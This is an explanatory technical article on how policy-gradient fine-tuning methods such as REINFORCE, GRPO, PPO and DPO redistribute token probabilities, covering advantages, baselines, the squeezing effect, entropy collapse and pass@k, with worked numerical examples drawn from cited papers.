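# Negative advantages and entropy collapse: how policy-gradient fine-tuning redistributes probability

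## How a reward becomes a change in token probabilities

Policy-gradient fine-tuning trains a language model on answers it has written itself. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a general form and the name REINFORCE, for networks whose units produce random outputs.

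The method is common for training language models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Researchers call this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Since probabilities sum to one, making a wrong answer less likely makes something else more likely. Much research from 2025 and 2026 concerns where that probability goes, and why the models' output often becomes less varied as training continues.

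### Logits, softmax and the policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "3 + 4 =" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, "7", "6", "8" and "9", with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Adding 5 to all four logits would change nothing, because only the differences between logits matter.

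The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far. The usual notation is π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters. To write an answer, the model draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of an answer is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logs. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1, and log(0.1) = log(0.5) + log(0.2). The sum is more useful because it gives each token its own term.

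### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward. For a prompt x, that is the sum over all possible answers y of the answer's probability times its reward:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(y)

The reward comes from an outside checker and does not depend on θ, so differentiating J involves only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

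∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, as there are far too many possible answers. But the factor π_θ(y | x) is just the frequency with which the model produces y. Drawing answers from the model and averaging r(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over them gives the right result on average. For one sampled answer, the REINFORCE update is

change in θ = α · r(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

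where α is the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the sampled answer fastest. The reward multiplies this direction and enters nowhere else. A reward of 2 gives a step twice as long as a reward of 1, and a negative reward reverses the step.

The checker can be any program, because training needs its output but not its derivative. However, a single reward doesn't identify which part of an answer was wrong. Williams covered this case with an "episodic" version of the algorithm, in which one reward arrives after many steps and multiplies the sum of the gradients from all of them. A language model's answer is an episode of this kind. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes an RLVR setting in which every token of a correct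 answer receives +1 and every token of an incorrect answer receives −1. If a solution has forty lines of correct algebra and a mistake in the last line, the tokens in the correct lines also receive −1.

### Baseline and advantage

Williams's formula also includes a baseline b, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward r before multiplying. In the simplest case, the difference r − b is the advantage, usually written A. The advantage is positive for an answer that scored above the baseline and negative for one that scored below it.

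Subtracting a baseline b does not change the average update, provided that b does not depend on the sampled answer. The extra term in the expected update is −b times Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x), which equals −b times the gradient of Σ_y π_θ(y | x). That sum of probabilities is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Williams proved more generally that when all parameters share the same learning rate α, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of the expected reward, whatever the baseline.

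However, the baseline changes individual updates a great deal. For a prompt that the model solves a quarter of the time, rewards of 1 and 0 with no baseline give wrong answers a weight of zero, so training only raises the probability of correct answers. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 gives correct answers a weight of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, the weights are +1 and −1. The average update points in the same direction under all three schemes and is twice as long under the last, but the first scheme never directly lowers the probability of a sampled answer. The sign of a sample's weight therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the answer.

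The usual reason for using a baseline is that each training step estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and a good baseline makes that estimate vary less. Williams's theorem didn't show which baseline to choose, though he reported a general belief that comparing the reward with an estimate of the expected reward worked better. Many later methods get that estimate from a second neural network, the value function, which is typically as large as the language model being trained.

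### GRPO's standardised advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the second network. The AI company DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this saves the memory that the value function would occupy, and in exchange GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage is purely a comparison with the other answers to the same prompt. The algorithm samples a group of G answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

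A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Every token of answer i then gets the weight A_i.

Consider a group of eight answers of which two are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two sides balance, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 both come to about 3.46. (These figures divide by G inside the standard deviation. Code that divides by G − 1 gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

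With k correct answers out of G, the formula reduces to +√((G − k)/k) for a correct answer and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong one. For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
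| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger weight. On a hard prompt, a lone success gets a strong push up, while each failure gets a mild push down. On an easy prompt, a lone failure gets a strong push down.

The group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, so it is not quite the independent baseline that Williams's theorem requires. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the *other* answers. For a group of eight, this factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division, so the weights in the two-of-eight group become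 +0.75 and −0.25.

Bay and Yearick also show that the whole update on one prompt equals the mean gradient of the correct answers minus the mean gradient of the wrong ones, all multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. This standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and falls to zero as the group approaches all correct or all wrong.

When all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations and sets the advantage to zero. Other versions of the formula, such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), include a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation, and the result is still zero because the numerator is zero. Eight failures therefore produce no update, and neither do eight successes.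 *ExTra* (2026) contains a short proof of this, with the qualification that some versions of GRPO add a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards a fixed reference copy of itself and still applies when every advantage is zero.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, all G attempts succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about 66% for p = 0.05 and G = 8. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of prompts would give no signal at a group size of 8, and 17% at a group size of 64. These figures are calculated from recorded solve rates for one fairly weak model on one collection, but they show how much of a batch can drop out. One common remedy is to discard such groups,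 and the GRPO variant DAPO samples further prompts to replace them. The signal is zero only because of the group baseline. With raw rewards of +1 and −1, eight failures would each push down the probability of the sampled response.

### The PPO surrogate loss

The derivation so far requires on-policy training, in which the current model wrote the answers. But sampling takes a lot of compute, so engineers like to take several gradient steps on each batch, and the model drifts away from the version that produced it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the usual way of handling this drift, and GRPO borrows its loss. For each token, let ρ be the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability at the time of sampling. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), a "surrogate"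 objective that stands in for the expected reward. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had probability 0.30 when the model drew it, its gradient disappears above 0.36 if its advantage is positive and below 0.24 if its advantage is negative. A token that has moved the wrong way, such as one with a positive advantage whose probability has dropped to 0.20, keeps its gradient. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. On the first step after sampling, ρ equals 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with A in place of r. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train strictly on-policy, so this holds at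 every step.

### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements recur in the research on how training changes a model's variety. Entropy describes how spread out a next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

For the four-token example, with probabilities 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.95 using natural logarithms. The maximum for four tokens is log 4 = 1.39, reached when all are equally likely. If training raised "7" to 0.97 and left 0.01 for each of the others, entropy would fall to 0.17. It reaches zero when one token is certain. The exponential of the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is about 2.6 for an entropy of 0.95 and 1.2 for 0.17. Papers normally report an average. For example, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) average over the token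 positions in the model's answers to a batch of training prompts.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it counts variety only when it helps produce a correct answer. For example, on a test of two problems, a model that always solves the first and never the second has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of only 30%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat pass@1 as a measure of how well a model exploits what it already does, and pass@k at large k as a measure of how well it explores.

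Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight answers, two of them correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Using the observed 75% failure rate to compute 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 68%, but the paper shows that this method is biased.

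Their experiments also connect entropy to pass@k. They varied the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, so a higher temperature gives a flatter distribution with more entropy. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The more spread-out distribution was less accurate on a single attempt but more likely to produce a correct answer somewhere in 100 attempts. The link is loose, since entropy also rises when a model splits probability between two phrasings of the same step, which doesn't help it solve more problems.

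In the four-token example, suppose the model draws "6" and the checker marks the answer wrong. The update contains the log-probability of "6", multiplied by a negative advantage, but no term for "7", "8" or "9". Their probabilities still change, because softmax divides by a sum over all four logits and because the same parameters produce the model's other possible answers.

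## Where the probability goes when one sampled token is pushed down

When an update lowers the probability of a sampled token, that token's original probability determines which other tokens gain. If the model sampled its most likely token and the answer was wrong, the update raises the probability of every other token. If it sampled an unlikely token, the update often raises only the most likely token and lowers the rest, including tokens that played no part in the wrong answer.

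### The update at one position

To see why, treat the logits at one position as numbers that the optimiser can change directly. The REINFORCE update moves them along the gradient of log p_k, where k is the sampled token. Since log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), the derivative is 1 − p_k for the sampled token's own logit and −p_i for the logit of any other token i. One step therefore changes the logits by

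Δz = a(e_k − p)

Here a is the learning rate times the advantage, e_k is a list with 1 at position k and 0 elsewhere, and p is the list of probabilities. When a is negative, the sampled token's logit falls and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability.

A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For a small step, token i's probability changes by p_i times the gap between its own logit's change and the average change, where the average weights each token by its probability. That average is a(p_k − S), with S = Σ_j p_j², the sum of the squared probabilities. For an unsampled token this gives

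Δp_i ≈ −a · p_i · (p_i + p_k − S)

and for the sampled token

Δp_k ≈ a · p_k · (1 − 2p_k + S)

Wang and colleagues derive the same formula as a step toward their result about entropy. S is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is 1 when one token is certain and 1/V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

When the sampled token has a negative advantage, an unsampled token gains probability only if p_i + p_k is greater than S. S is an average of the probabilities, so it cannot exceed the probability of the most likely token. Pushing down the most likely token therefore raises the probability of every other token, and the most likely token always gains when a different one is pushed down.

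A real optimiser updates the model's weights, which changes the logits indirectly. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) works out the case where only the last layer is trained. The logits then change by the same formula, with *a* multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector that the frozen layers produce. When all the layers are trained, the update also changes the logits at other positions and for other prompts.

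### A five-token example

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The sum of their squares is S = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0016 + 0.0001 = 0.4342. Each row of the table shows what happens when the model samples one of the five tokens and the update penalises it with a = −1.

| Penalised token | Change in 0.60 | Change in 0.25 | Change in 0.10 | Change in 0.04 | Change in 0.01 |
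|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.141 | +0.104 | +0.027 | +0.008 | +0.002 |
| 0.25 | +0.249 | −0.234 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.002 |
| 0.10 | +0.159 | −0.021 | −0.123 | −0.012 | −0.003 |
| 0.04 | +0.123 | −0.036 | −0.029 | −0.054 | −0.004 |
| 0.01 | +0.105 | −0.044 | −0.032 | −0.015 | −0.014 |

These are first-order rates of change, and a real step would produce far smaller changes. With a = −0.001, every number would be about a thousandth as large. Wang and colleagues argue that the first-order formula is accurate in practice because learning rates are around 10⁻⁶.

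In the first row, the most likely token loses 0.141 in probability and all four alternatives gain. The second most likely token gains about three quarters of what was lost. This is desirable when a model is confidently wrong.

The last row looks very different. The penalised token had little probability to give up, and it loses only 0.014. The most likely token nevertheless gains 0.105, more than seven times as much. The rest comes from the three tokens in between, which the model didn't sample and which may have been perfectly good continuations. (The first row raises entropy and the last row lowers it.)

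The penalised token doesn't have to be very rare for this to happen. When the 0.25 token is penalised, another token gains only if its probability is above 0.4342 − 0.25 = 0.184, and only the most likely token meets that condition. In a flatter distribution, S is smaller and more tokens gain. If all five tokens had a probability of 0.20, S would also be 0.20, and the four unsampled tokens would gain equally.

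### Proportional sharing and squeezing

When a sampled token is pushed down, Wang and colleagues say the probability it loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already have, so all of them gain. Ren and Sutherland say it goes mostly to the token that was already the most likely, and that other tokens can lose probability. These accounts seem to conflict because they describe different operations, though Wang and colleagues present theirs as agreeing with Ren and Sutherland's.

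The proportional rule holds if only the sampled token's logit changes. Lowering z_k by a small amount ε changes every other probability by +ε · p_i · p_k, which is the same percentage for each. The full gradient step also raises the other logits, each by an amount proportional to its probability. This second part favours the likely tokens. For the penalised 0.01 token, the two parts add up as follows:

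| Part of the step | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the 0.01 token's logit by 1 | +0.0060 | +0.0025 | +0.0010 | +0.0004 | −0.0099 |
| Raise each logit by its token's probability | +0.0995 | −0.0461 | −0.0334 | −0.0158 | −0.0042 |
| Total | +0.1055 | −0.0436 | −0.0324 | −0.0154 | −0.0141 |

The second line of this table is the same whichever token the model sampled, while the first line grows with the sampled token's probability. When the 0.60 token is penalised, lowering its logit gives the others +0.15, +0.06, +0.024 and +0.006. Each of these is more than the second line takes away, so all four tokens gain. When a rare token is penalised, the first line is tiny, so the second determines whether each of the other tokens gains or loses probability.

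Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives an intuitive reason why pushing one token down strengthens the token that was already most likely. A token's softmax probability can be reduced by lowering its own logit or by making the denominator larger. Because the exponential function gets steeper as it rises, increasing the largest logit enlarges the denominator the most. The gradient step does both, so it raises the largest logit as well as lowering the sampled token's.

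### The squeezing effect in preference training

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They found it while studying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The DPO loss falls as the log-probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected answer, with both measured against a reference copy of the model. In the usual off-policy version, people or other models wrote the answers before training began, so the rejected answer may be one the model would almost never produce.

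Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowered the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland investigated this with four Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs at a time, from two public datasets, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. None of the answers they tracked became more likely during DPO.

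Ren and Sutherland then looked at the most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. By comparison, ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers raised the log-probability of those answers from −130 to −90. So the missing probability had gone to the tokens that were already most likely, which need not form a good answer. They suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

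The language-model runs mix positive and negative updates across thousands of examples, so they can't isolate the cause. A small classifier with 50 classes can. Ren and Sutherland gave it a single negative update in three situations:

- When the distribution was nearly flat, the lost probability spread evenly over the other classes.
- When a few classes held most of the probability and the update penalised the most likely one, class 11, the probability moved to its close competitors, classes 6, 9 and 10.
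- When the update penalised a class with a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 rose sharply and all the others fell, including 6, 9 and 10.

They also proved that, whatever the step size, the penalised class always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining classes always gains it. Squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked, when the penalised class is less likely and when the step is larger.

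Their counterintuitive remedy was to run supervised training on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the later penalty would fall on answers that were no longer unlikely. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the standard pipeline's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly favoured the standard pipeline.

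A later test of Ren and Sutherland's extra training was less encouraging. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on one of the same datasets. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.4, while the most likely tokens gained 5.9. With the extra training, preferred answers still fell by 12.2, though unrelated answers fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. When Mouiche and Bahi shrank the penalty on a rejected answer once it had become unlikely, preferred answers rose by about 1.2, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers was smaller. The two papers measured different things on different models, so the extra training may improve answers without fixing the fall in probability. But the success of the shrinking penalty fits the derivation, because shrinking the penalty removes the updates that squeeze the most.

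### Rare tokens under on-policy sampling

In RLVR, the model writes the answers it is trained on. Ren and Sutherland expect this to reduce squeezing, because a model mostly samples tokens with high probability. In the five-token example, it would draw the 0.01 token about once in a hundred samples.

However, when it does draw that token, the push is large, because the gradient of log p_k has no factor of p_k to shrink it. The logit of the 0.01 token moves by 0.99 times a, compared with 0.40 times a for the 0.60 token. In units of a, the length of the step over all five logits is √(1 − 2p_k + S), which is 1.19 for the 0.01 token and 0.48 for the 0.60 token.

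When PPO or GRPO pushes down a sampled token k, the logit of each alternative i rises in proportion to p_i on the first step. The importance ratio divides p_k by its value at the time of sampling, so the factor of p_k in the derivative cancels. Some papers instead state that the rise is proportional to p_k · p_i, which comes from differentiating p_k itself and would make the push on a rare sampled token negligible.

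The average effect still depends on how often each token is sampled. If every token sampled at this position gets the same penalty, weighting each row in the first column of the five-token table by how often its token is sampled gives −0.084 from the 0.60 token itself, +0.062 from the 0.25 token, +0.016 from the 0.10 token, +0.005 from the 0.04 token and +0.001 from the 0.01 token. These add up to zero, as do the weighted values in every other column, because a constant penalty is a baseline and a baseline doesn't change the average update.

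This result limits what squeezing can explain in RLVR. In on-policy training, the model samples its most likely token most often. If all penalties are the same size, the penalties on that token undo the squeezing caused by penalties on other tokens. For the distribution to narrow on average, the less likely tokens must receive a larger share of the penalties than of the samples, for instance because they lead to wrong answers more often. The balance holds only on average, so a batch may contain a rare token at one position and no compensating sample of the likely token there. Off-policy training has no such balance, because the model being trained didn't sample the tokens.

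Positive updates can also cancel squeezing when they apply to the same position. If one answer starts with token i and has advantage a, and another starts with token j and has advantage −a, the combined change in the logits is a(e_i − p) − a(e_j − p) = a(e_i − e_j). The terms in p cancel, which removes the extra boost to likely tokens. At the first token, they cancel across a whole GRPO group because the advantages add up to zero, as long as the loss gives every answer the same weight per token. A few words later the answers have diverged, and most positions belong to a single answer, so no other update cancels the term in p.

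Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs despite this partial cancellation, using a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts the next token from the current one. He trained it on random sequences, some with positive updates and some with negative updates of equal strength. The distributions became more peaked, whereas training with positive updates alone made them flatter. The data contained no pattern to learn, so the concentration came from the updates. However, fixed random sequences are off-policy data, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is when the model trains on sequences it generates.

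### Evidence from RLVR

Several papers since 2025 have attributed the loss of variety in RLVR to squeezing. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, infer squeezing from test results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics questions and counted how often the model solved each problem in five olympiad-level sets. The solve rate on some problems did not improve with training. They also trained on sets of 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 questions and measured pass@128 on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, every 100 steps. Pass@128 did not rise steadily with any of the three training sets.

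A plateau in pass@128 is compatible with squeezing, but it has many other possible causes, and these experiments didn't record token probabilities. After GRPO training on 3,000 questions, pass@128 was higher than before on all five tests for the 7B model, but lower on four of the five for the 1.5B model. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model starts with a sharper distribution, which would make squeezing worse, but they did not check this.

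The proposed remedy, SPS, alternates GRPO with short phases of supervised training on the model's own sampled answers, favoring unlikely ones. With the 1.5B model and 3,000 questions, its pass@128 was higher than GRPO's on three tests and equal on two. With the 7B model and 5,000 questions, it was lower on three tests and higher on one. Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

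*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes a loop that could make squeezing permanent. Rewarding one correct path lowers the probability of other valid paths. Penalties on wrong answers then shift probability to the most likely token and don't restore the alternatives. As the alternatives become rarer, the model stops sampling them, so rewards can no longer raise their probability.

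Three models were trained with GRPO on the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on five benchmarks, with k set to 256 for the three small benchmarks and 16 for the two large ones. Average pass@k, a measure of coverage, dropped from 55.1% to 43.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but by only 1.4 and 0.4 points for the two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters.

The paper also reports that squeezing would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning steps, a figure based on a model before any reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues fed reference solutions to 1,000 problems into Qwen2.5-Math-7B and checked how the model ranked each next token. The reference token came first 83.8% of the time and was among the top eight 97.5% of the time. The 16% is therefore how often the model's first choice differed from one particular written solution. Many of those first choices could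 be different wordings of the same step.

With their remedy, an update that pushes down a token from a wrong answer also raises the combined probability of the eight tokens that the original model ranked highest, leaving out the penalised one. Average pass@k for the Llama model rose to 47.1%, recovering less than a third of what GRPO had lost. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the top token's average probability was 0.849 with this method and 0.878 with plain GRPO. The recovery may be modest partly because the upward push on each token is proportional to its current probability, so it is very small for a token already close to zero.

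Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurements in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. At every position in the sampled answers, they ranked the candidate tokens by probability and tracked the average log-probability at each rank during training. They did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, under GRPO and two variants, one that trains only on correct answers and one that trains only on wrong ones.

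With GRPO, the average log-probability of the sampled tokens moved towards that of the top-ranked tokens, which means the model was choosing its top-ranked token more and more often. The gap between that token and the rest also widened. Training only on correct answers sped up this concentration, while training only on wrong answers slowed it but did not stop it. The wrong-answer result is the best evidence for squeezing in RLVR, because there were no positive updates to cause the concentration. It is not proof, because the curves average over all positions and so don't separate the effect of penalising unlikely tokens from that of penalising the top one, or from changes that spread from other positions.

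Peng and colleagues connect the concentration to pass@k with a calculation. If K answers reach the same position, the expected number of different next tokens is Σ_i (1 − (1 − p_i)^K). For the five-token example and K = 8, this is 2.8. If training changed the probabilities to 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.007 and 0.003, it would fall to 1.4, and most of the eight answers would continue with the same token.

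Their remedy, CaSP, strengthens the penalty in wrong answers only when the sampled token is the most likely one. This is the case in the first row of the five-token table, where every alternative gains probability. In correct answers, CaSP shares a small part of the reward among the top few candidates. Both changes apply only at positions with high entropy.

On six mathematics benchmarks, CaSP brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average pass@1 of 43.4% and a pass@256 of 80.5%, compared with 41.7% and 76.1% for GRPO. Training only on wrong answers reached almost the same pass@256, 80.3%, but a lower pass@1 of 39.5%. Applying CaSP to every token, rather than only at selected positions, cut pass@1 by 9.3%. The method shares rewards only among the current top candidates, so it can't directly bring back a token that has already dropped out of that group.

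## Why punishing failures and rewarding successes train differently

Zhu and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for its correct answers lost much of its variety, while one penalised only for its wrong answers kept most of it. The two methods give the same update on average, because a model's chances of answering a prompt correctly and incorrectly add up to one, and raising one lowers the other. They differ in how the update from each sampled answer changes the probabilities of the other answers.

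### The same gradient on average

Let P be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) gives correct answers a weight of +1 and ignores wrong ones. Its expected update is the sum of π(y) · ∇ log π(y) over all correct answers, which equals ∇P. Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) gives wrong answers a weight of −1 and ignores correct ones. Its expected update is −∇(1 − P), which is also ∇P.

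With rewards of 1 and 0, PSR is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0 and NSR is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected update, so it is the same for both methods.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with its own logit. A and B are correct, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and C is wrong, with probability 0.7. Sampling an answer k with weight a changes the logits by a(e_k − p), as it did for tokens.

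| Sampled answer | Chance | Logit changes under PSR (A, B, C) | Logit changes under NSR (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | none |
| B | 0.1 | −0.2, +0.9, −0.7 | none |
| C | 0.7 | none | +0.2, +0.1, −0.3 |
| Average | | +0.14, +0.07, −0.21 | +0.14, +0.07, −0.21 |

A baseline b between 0 and 1 blends the two methods, weighting correct answers by 1 − b and wrong ones by −b. GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, so GRPO is close to PSR on prompts the model nearly always fails and to NSR on prompts it nearly always solves.

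If P is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly, the average of ∇ log π(y) is ∇P / P over correct answers and −∇P / (1 − P) over wrong ones. These averages point in opposite directions, so any method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with weights that depend only on the group's rewards, will on average move the model along ∇P on that prompt. The size of the move can differ between methods.

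### What single updates do

In the table, rewarding A lowers the logit of B, which is also correct. Penalising C raises both.

When A is rewarded, B's probability rises slightly at first, because C's logit drops much further than B's. To first order, the probabilities of A, B and C change by +0.228, +0.024 and −0.252. But A gains more than nine times as much as B, and once C's probability has shrunk, further updates on A reduce B's probability too.

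The next table shows several updates with a step size of 1, which is far larger than any real training step but makes the pattern visible. Each sequence of updates brings the total probability of a correct answer to roughly 70% or 75%.

| Updates | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| Two positive updates on A | 0.698 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Two positive updates on B | 0.158 | 0.579 | 0.263 |
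| One positive update on A, then one on B | 0.371 | 0.306 | 0.323 |
| Three negative updates on C | 0.586 | 0.177 | 0.237 |

Under PSR, the result depends on which correct answer the model samples first. A's share of the correct probability rises from 67% to 83% if the model samples A first, and drops to 40% if it samples B first. The first two correct samples are the same answer 75% of the time, compared with 56% if the model did not update between them.

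A's expected share, weighted by the probability of each first draw, is 69%, barely higher than at the start. PSR therefore has little built-in preference for either answer here. But a training run gets only one sequence of draws, and later updates don't systematically reverse the effect of chance early draws. Under NSR, A's share rises to 77% regardless of which correct answer came up first, because penalising C raises the logit of the likelier correct answer more.

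The gap between the logits of A and B grows by an average of 0.07 per sampled answer under both methods, but the standard deviation of this change is 0.53 under PSR and 0.046 under NSR. Averaging over a group of eight answers reduces the standard deviations to 0.19 and 0.016, so chance still outweighs the average change under PSR. Larger batches and smaller learning rates both reduce the role of chance, because the model samples more answers before its policy changes much.

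The methods also behave differently once the wrong answer has almost disappeared. NSR has nothing left to penalise and stops, which Zhu and colleagues count among its advantages. GRPO stops too. PSR continues to push up whichever correct answer it samples. These pushes average to zero, so the split between A and B changes at random. The steps shrink as one answer approaches certainty, so a model that comes to give one answer almost every time can stay that way for a long time.

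NSR has a corresponding weakness when there are several wrong answers, since penalising one raises the logits of the other wrong answers too. However, if those answers become more likely, the model samples them more often, and training then penalises them as well.

### How a baseline can change where training ends

Researchers traditionally chose baselines to reduce variance. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) identifies the long-term average reward as the best constant baseline for this in a limiting case. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that two baselines with equal variance can lead to different final policies.

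Chung and colleagues studied bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, or "arms", and receives a reward. One problem had three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the best arm 0.6% of the time and the worst arm 88% of the time. They calculated the baseline that minimizes variance, then trained the policy 15 times with that baseline plus 0.5 and 15 times with it minus 0.5. Both changes increase the variance by the same amount.

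Every run with the higher baseline ended at the best arm. With the lower baseline, policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline itself also settled on that arm.

A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive advantage, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline gives most sampled actions a negative advantage, which pushes the agent to try something else. Chung and colleagues proved that in one three-arm problem, the agent can converge to a suboptimal arm with the minimum-variance baseline, but converges to the best arm with probability 1 with a certain higher-variance baseline.

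These results are for the natural policy gradient, which divides the step on a sampled action's logit by that action's probability, so steps on unlikely actions are very large. In a two-arm problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse arm, depending on the step size. Chung and colleagues proved that with the ordinary gradient, the policy eventually converges to the better arm in this problem, though in their experiments it could still remain stuck near the worse one.

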